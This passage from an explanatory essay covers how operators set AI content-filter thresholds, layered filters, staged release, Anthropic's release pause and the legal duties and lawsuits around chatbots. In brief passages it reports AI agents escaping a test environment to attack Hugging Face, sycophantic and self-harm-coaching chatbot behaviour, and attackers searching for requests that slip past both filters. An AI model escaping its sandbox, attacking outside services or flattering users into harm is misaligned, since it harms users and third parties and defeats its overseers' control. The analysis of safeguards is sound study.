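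Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be but acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better protections. In a separate privacy audit of its programme for outside researchers, testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who deliberately adds conversations to a study. They doubt that more checks of the same kind will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues had explained that such guarantees are hard to apply to a tool that produces written descriptions.

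Clio could not have identified the Tumbler Ridge attacker, even if its privacy protections worked perfectly. A reviewer trying to prevent an attack needs to find a specific person, but those protections discard any group with too few accounts so that no description can point to one person.

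## Choosing error rates, layers and legal duties

An operator must set its filters without knowing which messages are harmful or exactly how often a new model will misbehave. Running no filter is also a choice, because it lets everything through. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a simple rule for setting a filter's threshold.

### When to block

Let p be the estimated probability that an answer is harmful. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a harmless answer and C_harm the cost of passing a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the answer is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_block. Passing is a mistake only if the answer is harmful, so its expected cost is p · C_harm. Blocking is cheaper when

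(1 − p) · C_block < p · C_harm

and solving for p gives

p > C_block / (C_block + C_harm)

Suppose that blocking a harmless answer does 1 unit of damage and passing a harmful one does 999. The threshold for blocking is then a 0.1% chance that the answer is harmful. Out of 1,000 answers at that threshold, about 999 are harmless and one is harmful. Blocking them all does about 999 units of damage, and so does passing them all.

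The threshold for blocking a reply depends only on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. If letting through a rude reply is four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 20%. If letting through help with a weapon is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million. An operator that uses one threshold for every subject will therefore be too strict about insults, too lax about weapons, or both.

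The rule can justify blocking even when most of the blocked messages are harmless. The filter in the earlier example, with a precision of 1.9%, caught 95 harmful messages and flagged 5,000 harmless ones. If each wrong block counts as a loss of 1 and each missed harmful message as a loss of 999, blocking all the flagged messages gives a total loss of 5,000, while letting them all through gives about 95,000.

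The threshold is lower for a milder response than blocking. Suppose the operator sends a doubtful question to a weaker model, and an honest user loses only a tenth as much as they would from a refusal. The threshold then falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%, provided the weaker model can't supply the dangerous part of the answer.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A filter is calibrated if, among all the messages to which it gives a probability of 0.1%, about one in 1,000 is harmful. Raw filter scores are rarely calibrated. Suppose half the examples in a filter's training data were harmful, compared with one in 10,000 real messages. If that is the only difference between the training data and real messages, the operator has to divide the odds by 9,999. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 in the training data but 19 to 9,999 in real use, a probability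 of about 0.19%. A message needs a raw score of about 0.91 to reach the 0.1% threshold.

An operator who skipped this correction and blocked everything with a raw score above 0.001 would block messages with a one-in-10-million chance of being harmful. This would include the earlier question about cakes, which scored 0.02.

Smaller errors also cause large losses. Suppose a filter gives a million messages a probability of 0.05% when the true figure is 0.5%. The operator lets them through and the loss is about 5 million, five times the loss of about 1 million from blocking them. If the filter instead estimates 0.2% when the truth is 0.02%, the operator blocks a million messages and the loss is about 1 million, again five times the loss of about 200,000 from letting them through.

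Calibration is hard to check at such low probabilities. If reviewers read 10,000 messages near the 0.1% threshold, they should find about 10 harmful ones. If they find 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If they mislabel one in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful, the count doubles. Calibration is far easier to check at a threshold of 20%, but the most dangerous subjects have the lowest thresholds.

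### Whose costs count

Nobody can look up the right value of C_harm. With C_block fixed at 1, a regulator who sets C_harm at 9,999 should block any message with more than a 0.01% probability of harm, while a researcher who sets it at 99 should block only above 1%. They will disagree about every message between those thresholds, even if they trust the same filter. A better filter would place fewer messages in that range, but it wouldn't show whose value of C_harm was right.

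The two errors also harm different people. A wrongly blocked answer harms the scientist who needed it, while a missed threat harms the victim of an attack, and the operator who chooses the threshold may suffer little from either. Operators can also misjudge the harm from blocking because blocked answers leave few traces. Amer and colleagues point out that telling users about a filter doesn't tell them what they have lost. Commercial pressure discourages excessive blocking, however, since customers who get too many refusals can switch to a competitor.

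### Acting on an uncertain forecast

The same reasoning applies to the decision to release a model. Because the expected harm is proportional to the failure rate, the designer needs the average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model fails once in a million answers and a 10% chance that it fails 100 times in a million. The average is 10.9 failures per million, so a forecast that gives only the most likely rate would understate the expected harm by a factor of almost 11.

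The designer can also check whether a plausible forecast error would change the decision. Suppose a forecast predicts 10 harassing answers per 100,000 and is as accurate as OpenAI's replays, which had a median error of a factor of 1.5 and a worst error of a factor of about 21. If the operator tolerates 500 per 100,000, even a 21-fold underestimate would leave the real rate at about 210, below the limit. With a limit of 12, a 1.5-fold underestimate would put the real rate at 15, so the operator should add a filter, start with fewer users or measure again.

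### Two filters and shared errors

Operators often use several filters so that one can catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages and their errors are independent, both miss only 10% × 10% = 1%. If they fail on exactly the same messages, both miss 10% and the second filter adds nothing. Real pairs usually fall in between. For two filters with the same miss rate q, and a correlation of ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

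q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

With q at 10%, this is 1% + 9% · ρ, so a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate to 3.7%.

A second filter also affects harmless messages. The table assumes that each filter misses 10% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

| The system blocks a message if | Errors | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter flags it | Independent | 1% | 1.0% |
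| Either filter flags it | Identical | 10% | 0.5% |
| Both filters flag it | Independent | 19% | 0.0025% |
| Both filters flag it | Identical | 10% | 0.5% |

Anthropic's linear probe and separate small filter were a useful pair because they tended to make different mistakes. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 indirectly measure the errors that a model shares with its filters. In the reasoning mode, the model broke the policy less often, but the filters caught a smaller share of the violations. If the filters had caught the same share in both modes, about 0.26% of the reasoning mode's images would have been violations that got through. The actual figure was 0.8%. The violations that remained in the reasoning mode were apparently harder for the filters to catch too, though the two modes may differ in other ways.

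Two filters are likely to share errors if they were trained on similar examples. If neither was trained on much Igbo, adding the second will do little to protect people who write in it. Layers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the text, as when one setting turned off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors. If two otherwise independent filters have a joint miss rate of 1%, and 1% of traffic bypasses both, that rate roughly doubles to 2%.

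Attackers look for requests that both filters miss, which makes the problem worse. If 1% of harmful requests get past both, even an unskilled attacker who tries 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A second layer helps most when it has information the first lacks, such as the user's history or the actions an agent is about to take.

### Where to be strict

Each strict filter an operator adds blocks more harmless traffic. Anthropic's filter for chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to refusals. If an operator ran 20 such filters, each for a different subject and with independent errors, it would block about 7% of harmless traffic. It therefore makes sense to keep the strictest filters for the few subjects on which a single answer could help kill many people. But a weapons filter doesn't help someone with suicidal thoughts, so the operator still needs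 milder measures, such as more careful replies and later review, for everyday harms.

Verifying users can help an operator distinguish a scientist from an attacker who sends the same question. If 0.5% of the people who ask it mean harm and the operator's threshold is 0.1%, the operator should block it. But if verified laboratory staff are 100 times less likely to mean harm, their probability is about 0.005%, and the operator should answer them. However, people without a recognised employer lose access, and a thief can get in with a stolen verified account. The reliability of verification also depends on who does the checking, as Anthropic learned from the outside vendors that vetted its contractors.

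Operators can also set stricter rules for a group of users, such as teenagers. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. OpenAI told Levy that its model for teenagers has safeguards to reduce their exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit content. These safeguards can't help a teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult.

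Staged release limits the damage from a failure that nobody predicted. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers, a first stage of a million answers produces about 10 failures, while a billion answers would produce 10,000. This helps only if the operator notices the first 10 failures. OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, did not prevent the update's release. A short trial will also miss harm that develops over weeks, and it may not include the most determined attackers.

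A company can phase in its own staff's use of a model in the same way. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting the model's use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

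Controlling an agent's actions can be more reliable than judging its text, but only if the agent can't act unmonitored. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the test environment was flawed and exploitable, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. A rule against outside connections would have covered this attack without any need to judge text, but it wouldn't stop agents that found an unmonitored route.

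### Anthropic's release pause

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models (Amodei, 2026). CyberScoop quotes him as saying the pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which did not yet meet the standard that Anthropic thinks more capable models require. The pause has pushed back some launches. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz reports was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

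One reason a more capable model may need a better filter is that the threshold for blocking a message falls as the potential harm rises. If a new model's help with a weapon would be ten times as harmful as the old model's, the threshold falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. With the same filter, the operator has to block many more harmless messages or accept more expected harm. To avoid both, the operator has to wait for a filter that better separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

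This is a rare example of a company delaying a release because of the quality of its filters, even though the delay costs it sales. But Amodei's statement doesn't give the filters' error rates or the standard they missed, so outsiders can't judge how large the gap was or whether Anthropic has closed it. A pause by one company also does nothing about its competitors' models, though Amodei hopes that others will follow such examples. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less hopeful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low for future ones.

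### What the law requires

Three of the main laws and codes that apply to chatbots do not require them never to give a harmful answer. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that the governor approved on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), comes closest to an absolute ban. According to the official digest, which Plural Policy (2025) reproduces, an operator must not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. A single harmful answer therefore does not appear to break the law if the operator has a proper protocol and follows it.

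SB 243 also requires the operator to publish details of its protocol and, from 1 July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post data from the reports. The reports must say how many times the chatbot referred users to a crisis service, but this count doesn't include the times it should have done so and didn't. The section of the law in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025) requires the operator to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one.

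People who suffer an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000, according to *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The Forum also warns that the law's scope is uncertain, because whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot may depend on subjective judgements, such as whether a customer's repeated visits count as a "sustained" relationship.

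The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 sets a duty closer to reasonable care. Services it covers must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Services that children are likely to use must also run proportionate systems designed to keep children from seeing content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A service can therefore comply even if some of this content gets through. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the Act also covers chatbots that search the web or let users share generated content with other users. A private chatbot that does neither could fall outside those duties as Parliament first passed them.

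The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the largest risks, which it calls "systemic", and to report serious incidents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs its safety chapter proposes its own acceptable level of risk in advance, adds a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards, and explains its conclusions to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

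In the United States, courts may also hold a company liable after harm occurs. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examined defamation, speech that is part of a crime, and wrongful death, and found many obstacles to holding anyone liable for a model's words. One open question was whether Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, also covers text that a model generates. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argued against both broad immunity and broad liability, and wanted the law to encourage specific technical safeguards.

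Liability can bring an operator's costs closer to society's. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, C_harm becomes its own cost, and it has a reason to lower its threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as proposing that AI companies should be liable when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield them from that liability. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that liability alone is enough. A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest at deterring the largest disasters.

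### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that the states rely on their consumer protection laws and also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works.

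OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and asked for industry-wide rules. It also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

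The usage figures are a weak defence because they are averages, and the allegations concern a minority of users whose experience is lost in an average. The point about perfection is true but answers only part of the case. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers and failing to disclose known risks adequately. A court could accept that some failures are inevitable and still find that OpenAI publicly promised more safety than its own tests supported. The allegations remain unproven.

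In California's separate suit over the attack on Hugging Face, the state's Attorney General states that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and also that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These claims are compatible, because a company may be unable to predict which agent will misbehave or how, and still have good reason to expect that one eventually will.

### Publishing error rates

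Amer and colleagues prefer a stated error rate to a general promise of safety, because a general promise exposes a company to accusations of deception and makes it hard to hold the company to a standard. They also want the operator to describe what its safeguards are known to block by mistake, distinguish proven guarantees from measured reliability, and name who reviews the cases that go wrong.

In a statement of this kind, an operator might commit to at most 10 harassing answers per 100,000 in ordinary English conversations, and at most a 1% chance that an expert with 40 hours gets usable help with a chemical weapon. The operator would need separate evidence for each figure, because a sample of ordinary conversations can't measure what an expert attacker could do. It would also have to publish the expected number of failures beside the rate, because 10 in 100,000 still means 100,000 harassing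 answers in every billion.

Publishing forecasts, and later the outcomes, would also test the company's judgement. OpenAI already includes forecasts in some system cards, but it couldn't fairly check those for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its measurements too much. A useful rule would require the company to keep the old graders and run them again after release. Someone outside the company should be able to repeat the count. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators with such access could check published rates without making users' conversations public.

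The main objection is that a tolerated error rate makes harm seem legitimate. At a press conference about the suits, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Bird answered, "we refuse to accept that", according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. The people harmed by tolerated errors did not choose the rate, and many get none of the benefit. A company could also treat the published limit as an allowance and stop improving once its error rate fell below that limit.

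But every chatbot already has a failure rate, whether or not anyone names it. Publishing the rate lets a regulator, a court or a parent object to it, whereas secrecy leaves the company as the only party that can decide whether it is acceptable. The objection to naming a rate is much stronger against a rule that would protect a company from lawsuits as long as its failure rate stayed below a limit. Such protection is unnecessary, and Amodei's view that compliance should not shield a company from liability would rule it out.

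Publication also creates a risk for the companies that measure most carefully. California is using OpenAI's knowledge of its models' behaviour as evidence against it, and a company that never tested its models would have less to disclose. If publishing were voluntary, some companies might decide to measure less. A duty on all large operators to test and publish would remove much of the advantage of measuring less.

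A tolerated error rate should also cover only failures that the operator has not yet found or cannot yet reasonably fix. When Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images of people an hour, the standard for xAI was how quickly it could stop this, and no published error rate would have excused letting it continue.
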